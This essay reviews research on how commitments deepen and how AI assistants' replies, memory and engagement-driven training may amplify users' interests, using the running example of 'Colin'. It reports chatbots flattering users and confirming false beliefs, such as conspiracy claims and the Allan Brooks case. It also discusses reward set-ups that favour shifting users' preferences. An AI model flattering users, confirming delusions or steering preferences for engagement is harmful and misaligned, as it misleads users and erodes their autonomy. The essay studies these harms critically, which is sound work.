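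Most side bets are less deliberate. If Colin tells everyone at work that he is on day 200, he will lose some pride as well as some exercise if he misses a day. He may have paid for a race, or made friends who only meet to run. These things make stopping worse without making the running itself any better. Howard Becker thought that side bets often arise from taking part in social organisations, so a running club can make it harder for members to quit as well as teaching them to run.

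*Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) reports that a 1990 meta-analysis by Cohen and Lowenberg combined 50 studies and found little support for the theory. But Cohen and Lowenberg also concluded that the studies had severe limitations, including in how they measured commitment. The theory may be wrong, or researchers may have tested it badly. Stakes such as a deposit or a public promise almost certainly keep people going in some cases, but it is uncertain how much of ordinary commitment comes from them.

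### Small steps and self-perception

Investing in something could also lead people to invest more by changing how they see themselves. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory that people partly work out their own attitudes by watching what they do, much as an observer would, especially when their feelings are unclear. A man who notices that he has run four times this week may conclude that he likes running.

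Psychologists often explain two experiments by Freedman and Fraser (1966) in this way. The experiments tested the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request first and a larger one later. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* describes both in detail. In the first, callers from an invented consumer group telephoned women in Palo Alto, California. They asked some women to answer a few survey questions about household soaps, asked others only to agree to answer them, and just told others about the group. Three days later, a caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the woman's home, listing her household products. Of the women asked to answer questions, 52.8 percent agreed to the visit, compared with 33.3 percent of those asked only to agree to the survey, 27.8 percent of those just told about the group, and 22 percent of those who had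 received no earlier call.

In the second experiment, people went to homes and asked residents to sign a petition or display a small sign, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, someone else asked them to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front garden. Of those asked earlier to display a small safe-driving sign, 76 percent agreed. So did about 47 percent of those who had received one of the other small requests, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those who had received none. Even the petition about beauty made people more likely to accept the driving sign, which suggests that they had come to see themselves as generally helpful and not just as supporters of road safety.

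Macmillan Learning points out that these figures include people who refused the small request. This makes the experiments more convincing as evidence of cause, because women who agree to a survey are probably more obliging to begin with, and comparing everyone who received the first request with everyone who didn't avoids that bias. Only about two thirds of the women agreed to the soap survey, and none of those who refused later let the men in, so the success rate among those who agreed must have been nearly 80 percent.

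Later research found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .17 between a small first request and later agreement, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agree overall, this means about 58 percent agree with the first request and 42 percent without it. The gap between the highest and lowest groups in the soap experiment corresponds to a correlation of about .32. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020), a direct replication of that experiment, found that the technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and that by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. People may have become more suspicious of strangers who ask to search their homes.

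Self-perception has a mixed record as an explanation. *To comply or not comply* tested it by telephone. Callers first asked some people to answer 8 questions, which almost anyone would accept, and others to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. Both groups were then asked to answer 30 questions for a different organisation. Compared with a control group, people who had accepted the small request were more likely to agree, and people who had refused the large one were less likely to. The theory predicts both results, because people also draw conclusions about themselves from refusing. However, it also predicts that a more demanding first step will have a greater effect, and the 1984 meta-analysis did not find this. Dolinski (2009) adds that people accept and refuse several requests every day. It is therefore unclear why a two-minute survey should still shape someone's view of themselves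 days later.

Two findings limit how far these experiments apply to Colin. The meta-analysis found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, meaning a request to help others, so it may apply better to a user who is drawn from one petition into years of campaigning than to a runner following a plan. The timing and the person asking also matter. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) found that a small request made people more likely to accept a larger one in every condition except when the same person asked again straight away, which made them less likely to agree. An assistant that responds to a user's success by immediately demanding more is in a similar position, although a user who asked for the next target may not experience it as a demand.

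### Escalation after bad results

The binding explanation is easiest to recognise when an investment goes badly. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action because of what you have already put in, despite signs that it is going badly. Money, time or effort that a person can't get back is a sunk cost, and in standard economic theory it shouldn't affect the next decision.

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested whether personal responsibility for a decision leads people to invest more in it. Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice president. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that someone else had already chosen. All the students then read that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and they divided another $20 million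 between the two. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then read that it had done badly gave it an average of $13.07 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9 million, a little less than half.

Staw thought the students were trying to justify their first decision. In later experiments, Schultze and colleagues (2012) found a possible mechanism. People responsible for starting a course of action were biased towards reinvesting when they evaluated new information about it, and this bias partly explained their escalation. Colin might do something similar if he reads an article on shin pain and decides that it is about runners with bad shoes.

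Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had limited success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek et al., 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the projects that looked more promising. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists this failure and a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support in a preregistered test, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. The effect may exist under some conditions, but we shouldn't assume that a typical person will respond to failure by investing more.

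Research on cognitive dissonance has also somewhat weakened the case for self-justification, which draws on the theory that people change their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of acting against them. A large attempt by Sleegers and colleagues to replicate one major type of dissonance experiment failed. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), they stress that this failure does not disprove the theory.

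Some apparent escalation may not be irrational. A project that has absorbed more money is often closer to completion, so the next dollar spent on it achieves more. Conlon and Garland (1993) separated the effects of money spent and closeness to completion, and found that people responded to how nearly complete a project was but not to how much it had already cost. If Colin is in the last week of a nine-week plan and feels tired, he may finish because only a week remains. An observer could easily think he kept going because he had already put in eight.

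### Does it matter whether someone is "a voter"?

Colin's change from "I run" to "I'm a runner" raises the question of whether a word can commit a person too. *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* (Bryan, Walton and colleagues, 2011) tested this with short surveys just before elections. Some people were asked how important it was to them "to be a voter", and others how important it was "to vote". The researchers then checked public records to see who had voted. In California's 2008 presidential election, turnout was 95.5 percent with the noun and 81.8 percent with the verb. In New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, it was 89.9 percent with the noun and 79.0 percent with the verb. These are very large effects for a change of a few words, and they come from small samples of 88 and 214 people.

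Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison in a much larger field experiment during primary elections in three states, and estimated a difference of about zero between the noun and the verb. A shorter, ordinary message encouraging people to vote did better than either. Bryan and colleagues replied that the new test used less prominent elections and reached some people several days before the election, when being a voter may not yet have felt important. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2018) ran another test under conditions closer to the original and again reported no effect, but Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) reanalysed those data and argued that there was one.

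The dispute is unresolved, but even the effect's defenders now say it depends on fairly specific conditions. An assistant is therefore unlikely to change much by calling Colin "a runner" once. These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of hearing the label daily for a year, or of a label that a person has earned through long effort, as Stebbins's amateur botanists have.

### Telling the explanations apart

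How someone responds to bad news is probably the most useful sign of why they are investing more. If Colin runs because practice has made running more rewarding, a warning about his shin should raise the expected harm of each run and lead him to run less. People can respond to reasons even when they have a strong habit. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that 11 years after the first US Surgeon General's report on smoking, in 1964, the information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent. If Colin is instead bound by his past steps, he may run as much as before or even more, especially if the plan was his own idea. Continuing to run can still be a response to a reason if he reads the warning carefully and decides that running is worth it, but if he questions every warning and accepts every reassurance, he looks more like the people in Schultze and colleagues' experiments.

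A break can help show whether capital or a side bet was keeping someone going, because capital fades gradually and a side bet can disappear overnight. In the example with β = 0.25, Colin levels off at 8 hours a month with a stock of 16. After three months without running, the stock is down to 2, and he starts again at 4.5 hours and builds up as before. If the streak was keeping him going, one missed day removes his reason to run, and he may never start again. He may also feel relieved. But a sudden end doesn't prove that he was bound, since strong addictions also end abruptly in Becker and Murphy's model, where consumption keeps falling towards zero once the stock drops below a critical level.

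How Colin reacts in the first month to a more expensive gym or a cheaper sport may not show much about what kind of habit he has. Stigler and Becker suggest that demand is highly elastic for beneficial addictions and inelastic for harmful ones, so a person with a harmful habit should barely react when it gets more expensive. Becker and Murphy conclude instead that the more addictive a good is, the more strongly people respond to a permanent price change in the long run.

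How Colin compares the alternatives is more informative. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* lists failure to recognise other options among the usual explanations of escalation. Suppose a pool opens near Colin's home, and swimming would keep him as fit without hurting his shin. He might have good reasons to refuse, because he has learned to run well and would be a clumsy swimmer. To test whether those reasons move him, someone could refund his race fee or let him count a swim towards his streak, which would leave his skills unchanged. If he then switches happily, the fee or the streak was a large part of why he kept running. If he still prefers to run, and can say what he would miss, his practice has probably given him something worth keeping.

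## How an assistant's replies can raise a user's commitment

Practice and side bets can deepen a person's commitment without anyone else's involvement. An assistant's replies can deepen it further, and each reply depends partly on what the user did with the previous one. Over a year, Colin and his assistant may have had several hundred of these exchanges.

### One turn of the loop

In week three, Colin writes that he has just run 3 km without stopping. His message reveals his interest in running and his rough level of ability. Li and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen to such information. The assistant can use it within the current chat, a memory feature can store it and retrieve it later, or the developer can use it to retrain the model, which affects other users too.

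The assistant may also infer things that Colin never said. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) distinguish explicit signals, such as a stated preference or a rating, from implicit ones, such as patterns in what someone asks. They don't assume that people would, on reflection, endorse the results of replies fitted to them, particularly when the signals are implicit.

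The assistant then congratulates Colin and suggests 3.5 km on Thursday. A target slightly above his level is ordinary good coaching, and a plan that stayed at 3 km would be poor. He runs the 3.5 km and reports back, so the next suggestion starts from there. If he had mentioned a sore shin, the assistant might have suggested a rest day. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes such exchanges with two probability rules, one for the model's next reply and one for the user's next message. Because the output of each rule is an input to the other, an early experience can affect the rest of the conversation. It can also discourage the user, since some people use an assistant less after they see it make mistakes.

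Earlier replies may also change how the model interprets new messages. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) describes a tired user who repeatedly refuses to write a report. The assistant knows from earlier chats that the user fears losing their job, so it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish. Similarly, after months of talk about his streak, Colin could say "I can't face it today" because he wants permission to rest, and get a pep talk instead. Yao's account is conceptual and has no data, but there is some evidence that models move towards their users. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a chatbot's stance shifted closer to the person's during a conversation.

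### What the user, the model and the company contribute

Colin's own enthusiasm accounts for much of his growing commitment. He likes improving and asks for the next target, and an indifferent user would soon stop asking. But two equally keen users could still get different replies, depending on how developers trained the model and what the company built around it.

Human approval seems to contribute fairly weakly to the model's habit of agreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people compared pairs of replies. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

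Developers also use AI models to grade replies during training, and the grading rules can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rules rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that challenged the user's position. They then trained a small model under rules for 20 such values, and under rules for their opposites. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases under the first set and 36.9 percent under the second. The researchers had picked values likely to show an effect, and randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. The experiment shows how grading rules could cause sycophancy, but not how much of the sycophancy in real products they cause.

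Models also praise people who haven't asked for praise. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models on messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations and selected because they tend to provoke problematic replies. The models gave unsolicited praise in 54 percent of the checks for flattery. Some unsolicited praise is harmless, such as congratulating someone on a first 3 km run, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are worse off. Across all nine kinds of behaviour tested, the best model broke the researchers' rules in 13.8 percent of checks, while some others did so in about 60 percent. This gap suggests that developers have a good deal of control over these behaviours.

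Developers choose whether and how an assistant remembers past chats, and the design can affect how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used extracted notes about past chats with models that read the chats themselves. The models using notes were more sycophantic, and the extraction step was a substantial part of the cause. A note about Colin's streak could leave out the evening when he said he was sick of it. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in one model, Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at building them.

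Companies can also add prompts to continue the conversation. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper about shopping assistants, includes an instruction for generating three follow-up options that the user can click. The options cover details or next steps if the user's request is broad, a broader subject if it is specific, and possible meanings if it is unclear. The instruction doesn't cover the case where the user has finished and needs no suggestion. A runner who asked an assistant built this way how to tie his laces might therefore be offered a race plan.

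Huang and colleagues call a tactic an engagement hook if it prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. By this definition, an unrequested teaser about tomorrow's "secret" to running faster is probably a hook, while the next run in a plan that Colin requested is not. Their design code also covers excessive notifications, but their test covers only replies. Notifications could matter a lot, because a nightly reminder would reach Colin even on days when he had decided not to think about running.

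Advertising could give a company a reason to want its assistant to raise users' commitment. Kirk and colleagues warn that providers could profit from over-reliance, much as social media companies profit by maximising time on the platform to sell advertisements. The incentive alone doesn't show that any particular assistant acts on it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained AI characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. The main training signal came from trained annotators who compared replies. The developers also predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to select training examples. In seven-day tests, seven of the eight models released after launch increased engagement, and the largest rise in how much active users engaged was 19.4 percent.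 The paper contrasts these characters with general assistants, whose main aim is to be useful, so it isn't evidence about how developers train the assistants that Ruth and Colin use.

A signal such as "the user continued" can also favour behaviour that no one would choose deliberately. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in the logs analysed, messages of romantic interest were associated with conversations more than twice as long.

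### An illustration with numbers

A small model can show how these contributions combine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let s be the strength of a user's interest, from 0 for none to 1 for an interest that dominates their life. In each session the assistant suggests something a distance d above the user's present level, and the user moves a fraction k of that distance:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + k × d

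Suppose Colin starts at 0.2, with k = 0.3 and d = 0.1. He moves up by 0.03 per session, which he would hardly notice, but after 20 sessions he is at 0.8. Each suggestion is equally modest relative to his position that day.

Most people have jobs, friends and tired legs that pull them back. Let this pull remove a fraction r of the distance between the user's present level and the starting level, s₀, in each session:

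sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + k × d − r × (sₜ − s₀)

With r = 0.1, interest stops rising when the push and the pull are equal, at s₀ + kd/r = 0.2 + 0.03/0.1 = 0.5. If Colin starts skipping dinners with friends and the pull weakens to r = 0.05, the same suggestions raise his interest to 0.8. The effect of an assistant's habits may therefore depend heavily on how much else a user has in their life.

Now suppose the user sets d. Ruth says she wants to reach 0.4, perhaps three runs a week, and stay there. Her assistant suggests steps of 0.1 until she is less than 0.1 from her goal, and then suggests only the remaining distance.

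| Who sets the step | Pull from the rest of life | Session 10 | Session 20 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, always 0.1 above the present level | None | 0.50 | 0.80 | Reaches 1 at session 27 |
| Assistant, always 0.1 above the present level | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | Settles at 0.50 |
| User, with a goal of 0.4 | None | 0.39 | 0.40 | Stays at 0.40 |
| User, with a goal of 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Stays at 0.35 |

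Ruth and Colin follow suggestions equally readily, and their first few sessions are identical. Their commitment later diverges because Ruth's assistant sets its suggestions relative to a goal she chose, while Colin's sets them relative to the level he has already reached. Ruth can still change her goal, and her assistant may influence that choice too. The model also doesn't distinguish healthy interests from unhealthy ones, since 0.8 could describe a contented club runner.

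### Preference amplification in recommender systems

Before chat assistants became common, researchers studied a similar loop in recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system that describes each item by a list of features, x, and each user by a list of estimated tastes, u. The system multiplies the matching entries and adds the results to get a score, z. It converts z into σ(z), the predicted probability that the user will like the item, and shows high-scoring items more often. It then uses the user's reaction to correct u.

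The researchers assume that people's tastes drift towards what suits them and away from what doesn't. The true probability that the user likes the item is

π = σ(z) + γ × α × r(z), where r(z) = K × z × exp(−z²)

In this formula, r is the drift, not the pull in the illustration above. It has the same sign as the item's score and is small once the user has a firm opinion. K is a constant that keeps r between −1 and 1, α keeps π between 0 and 1, and γ measures how easily the user is influenced.

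For a video with a score of 0.5 and a user with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 62 percent chance that the user will like it. The true chance is 79 percent, so the system raises its estimate. When the score reaches 0.6, the prediction is 65 percent, but the user has drifted as well and the true chance is now 82 percent, so the prediction is still too low and remains so after each further correction.

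Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, when the items are varied enough, the estimates can stop changing only if every entry in u is zero, meaning that the system predicts no likes or dislikes. From any other starting point, u grows in overall size at every step. In simulations with film and song ratings, both likes and dislikes became more extreme, and did so faster for users who were easier to influence. The researchers conclude that the strength of the effect is "ultimately up to the user", although people don't really choose how impressionable they are.

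The proof assumes that people drift, so it cannot show that they do. It also leaves out the pull of the rest of a person's life, so it resembles the first row of the table. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) instead simulates users who choose among recommendations according to their own preferences, and extreme topics appeal strongly to only a few of them. These users can ignore recommendations that don't appeal to them, which limits how far recommendations can change what they consume.

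Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a remedy on Facebook. They chose about 37,000 users for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw, and cut the scores of those videos to a tenth. Over three weeks, this group saw fewer such videos than a similar group without the change, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent. Weakening the loop therefore need not reduce a company's engagement. But they didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had drifted before the change.

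Li and colleagues hypothesize that a chat assistant could have more influence than a recommender system because it can write a new suggestion for each person and answer that person's objections. They call this a tightening of the feedback loop.

### Why later approval can reward changing the user

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show why training an assistant to satisfy its users can fail to avoid the problem. As in Kanwal and Tran's model, the system's actions can change θ, which here covers the person's beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. The reward for each action depends on θ, so someone has to decide whether to score an action using the person's θ from before or after it changed.

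In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100. If each round is scored by Bob's rating at the time, three rounds of conspiracy content total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is higher than the score for doing nothing. Training that maximises the total would favour converting him, although he was against it at the start.

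Scoring everything by the person's final preferences is worse in this respect, because the original objection then counts for nothing:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

Carroll and colleagues discuss a training objective that scores each of an assistant's actions and its result by the person's state of mind at the end. They imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food. Under this objective, the assistant could learn to soothe her worries about health instead, and she would end up truly satisfied. The researchers compare the standard method of training on human preferences to this objective because people judge replies after reading them, so flattery can be rewarded if it wins over the person judging.

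The same could happen with Colin. At 0.2 he would find nightly reminders annoying, but at 0.8 he might love them. If training rewards the rating he gives at the end of the year, an assistant can score well by moving him to 0.8, whether or not that is good for him.

Using only the person's first preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. An assistant that held Ruth to her first goal forever would have a similar fault.

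Developers could also train on single replies, so that the system isn't rewarded for influencing the user gradually. In Bob's case, influence only becomes worthwhile from the third round. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states of mind. If the system can get a higher average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged person, influence becomes the best policy over a long enough period. But short periods favor clickbait, because its reward comes at once and the loss of trust comes later.

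Real products can be optimized over both short and long periods. Nie and colleagues trained their characters on one reply at a time, but they switched to a different training method because it produced more engagement in week-long live tests. Choosing a method this way could reward effects that build up over several days, even though the training itself optimized only the next reply. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a longer-term feedback loop, in which developers keep training models on the preferences of people whom earlier models have influenced.

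Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences from a baseline, both in a single step and in total. Colin's case shows why the total matters. His commitment rose by 0.03 per session, so a limit of 0.05 per session would never have stopped it. The baseline is harder to settle, because if Colin would have joined a running club anyway, much of the increase would have happened without the assistant.

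### A loop that nobody has to plan

All of this can happen without anyone wanting Colin hooked on running. He wants to improve, the assistant answers his requests, and a product team may add reminders because users say they like them. Li and colleagues note that a harmful pattern can develop while both the user and the system pursue apparently reasonable goals. In Bob's case, too, the system need only be optimizing for a high score. This leaves open whether unintended influence can count as manipulation.

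Some parts of the loop have much more evidence behind them than others. Experiments show that the information about a user in a model's context can change its replies, and Meta's tests show that training can increase the use of a chat product. It is much less certain that replies deepen people's commitments to things outside the chat, or that assistants usually make suggestions just above a user's current level of commitment. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, expect memory and personalisation to increase long-term risks, but they are still calling for the collections of long-running conversations that researchers would need to test this.

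Colin's curve could rise even with k = 0. He might get fitter and keener for his own reasons and ask for harder plans, which the assistant would then supply. To test this, researchers could randomly assign beginners to plans whose targets rise either automatically or only on request, then compare the two groups' commitment a year later.

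## What studies of real conversations show

Researchers can study how assistants affect people's commitments by reading records of real chats or by running experiments. Records show how people use assistants in daily life, but not what the same people would have done without one. Experiments allow that comparison, but they often cover a single conversation lasting a few minutes, while Ruth and Colin used their assistants for a year.

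### How often users hand over their judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million of people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs or pull them away from their own values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The researchers count a value judgment as distorted if it doesn't reflect what the person values, and an action as distorted if it conflicts with those values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might be too busy to comment on a plan to clear it, and ask an assistant to write the comment. If the comment fails to express their view, their action is distorted even though they understood the facts and knew what mattered to them.

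A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they looked for users who left moral questions to Claude, such as whether they were a good person, and for actions, users who left personal decisions to it, such as what to write to a partner. Claude models rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of these ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a fairly lenient test with only four levels.

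Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe risks of distorted value judgments and of distorted actions were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Counting moderate risks as well, about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development.

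The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as regret. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent of conversations. In some of these, users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgments. Both results may be undercounts, because people whose values have shifted may not notice, and people who regret a message may never go back to the chat to say so.

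Colin's chats would probably get low ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't treat a change in behaviour as harmful in itself, and a target for Thursday's run is a minor decision. An assistant that said little about injury might count as giving biased information, a moderate risk on their scale, but a rater would have to notice what was missing. More importantly, they rated each conversation separately, so they could miss a change that builds up over a year of chats. These low rates are therefore poor evidence that gradual deepening is rare.

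### Conversations that escalate

Sharma and colleagues also grouped similar conversations and summarised what happened in each group. In most of the groups with a risk of false beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. In one group, users suspected that someone was watching them. Claude treated ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED", and the users came back with larger conspiracies. In another, users' claims to be prophets or divine beings escalated, and Claude agreed. Claude mostly endorsed claims that users brought to it and seldom invented its own, and users built on its answers.

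When users handed value judgments or actions over to the assistant, the risk mostly stayed level within a conversation. They asked for one verdict or script after another, on matters of similar weight. So the loop in which each message builds on the last is clearest when the user is committed to a belief, and there is less evidence of it in single conversations about what to do, which are closer to Colin's.

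*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines severe cases in more detail. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions. The sample therefore can't show how common such cases are or how they differ from other long chats.

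These cases can begin with ordinary activities. One participant started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. About half of the logs included new pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel.

In a well-known case that The New York Times reported in August 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. Over three weeks, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption. He asked many times whether this was real, and ChatGPT assured him that it was. He stopped believing it after a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him that it was very unlikely. Brooks later helped put the researchers in touch with participants. His case shows how far an everyday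 interest can go when an assistant keeps confirming false ideas, but it is weaker evidence about Colin, whose assistant told him only true things.

The researchers also tested which kinds of messages predicted that more would follow, allowing for how far into the conversation each message came. Conversations tended to continue longer after messages of romantic interest, and also after those in which the chatbot implied that it was sentient or that the user's ideas had grand significance. Chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages.

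This doesn't prove that such messages kept people talking. Someone already absorbed in an idea will probably write for longer and say things that invite a grand reply. Chatbots in the logs did respond to users in this way. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Isolation or lack of sleep could also make a person more likely both to talk for hours and to hold strange beliefs.

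An AI model applied the labels, so their reliability varies too. Conversations also ran longer after a chatbot misstated its abilities, but the model's labels for this behaviour agreed with human labels barely more often than expected by chance.

Even if a chatbot's behaviour did lengthen conversations, researchers would need other evidence to show that users had become addicted or truly attached to it. That evidence could include users trying and failing to cut down, or neglecting things they care about.

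### Whether agreement makes people more certain

Experiments make it much easier to identify causes, because researchers can randomly assign people to different assistants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Some talked to an assistant that endorsed what they had done, and others to one that disapproved. Afterwards, people whose assistant had endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point higher than the others on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

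In the other two experiments, people imagined a conflict and read a single reply about it. The effects were larger, and they didn't change significantly when the reply had a warm tone or when people believed a human had written it. If praise works on Colin in the same way, knowing that it comes from a program may not protect him.

However, Cheng and colleagues had no neutral assistant for comparison. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap could therefore mean that endorsement made people more certain, that disapproval made them less certain, or both.

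Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, avoided this problem by including people who had no assistant. They gave each of 1,510 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first chatted for about three minutes with either an ordinary assistant or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

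The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, in that an average of 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). They would have ended up further apart if the assistant had strengthened their leanings. The two sides moved closer by an at least marginally significant amount in 10 of the 30 decisions and further apart in only one. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, 82 percent expected the sides to move apart.

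The likely explanation is that even a flattering assistant gives people useful information. The sides moved closer when the assistant raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts, but not when people spent longer chatting. Telling the assistant to be more sycophantic weakened the effect, but the two sides were still not significantly further apart than they were among people who decided alone. So extra sycophancy pushed people back towards their first leanings, as Cheng and colleagues' results would suggest, but the information in the chat seems to have offset it.

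The same might not happen to Colin. The people in this experiment faced unfamiliar choices, usually with little money at stake, and none of the choices was part of their identity. By month twelve, Colin knows the basics of running, so his assistant has less to teach him and its praise may matter more. But he still knows little about injury, and an assistant that mentioned the risk might slow him down no matter how much it flattered him.

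### Whether users like being encouraged

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was much lower in conversations with signs of distorted actions, probably because those users often regretted what they had done. Low ratings may therefore help identify messages that users regret sending, but probably not false beliefs that they still hold.

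Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference for agreement. People who talked to the endorsing assistant trusted it more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann seem to have found the opposite, since their participants rated the extra-sycophantic assistant as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

These results may be compatible. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the other assistant told people they were wrong, while in Conlon and Schwardmann's, the other assistant was already agreeable. People may like agreement only up to a point, and ordinary assistants may already have reached that point. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

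Training on human approval does not necessarily increase encouragement, even if users reward it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies so that developers can train an assistant to produce better ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking replies this way barely changed the share that took over the user's judgment. This preference model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the result may not apply to a company that trains only on thumbs-up ratings.

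### Political commitments

Conlon and Schwardmann summarise a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues that directly tested whether chatbots strengthen political views on four highly polarised issues. Standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, but models instructed to agree or disagree with the user sometimes did.

Disagreement could also make people hold their views more firmly. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them from a particular political stance. The chatbots changed people's attitudes overall, and people with moderate views seemed easier to convince. People with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. This last finding comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so it is still a hypothesis. If it is right,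 an assistant that argues with a devoted campaigner to moderate their commitment could deepen it instead.

Whether people notice that a chatbot disagrees with them may depend on how it disagrees and which side it seems to be on. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which each chatbot appeared to belong to the participant's political side or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Most participants noticed whether their chatbot agreed with them, but disagreement was harder to notice when it came from their own side, possibly because the chatbots were so respectful. Colin might similarly miss a warning about his shin if his assistant worded it very gently.

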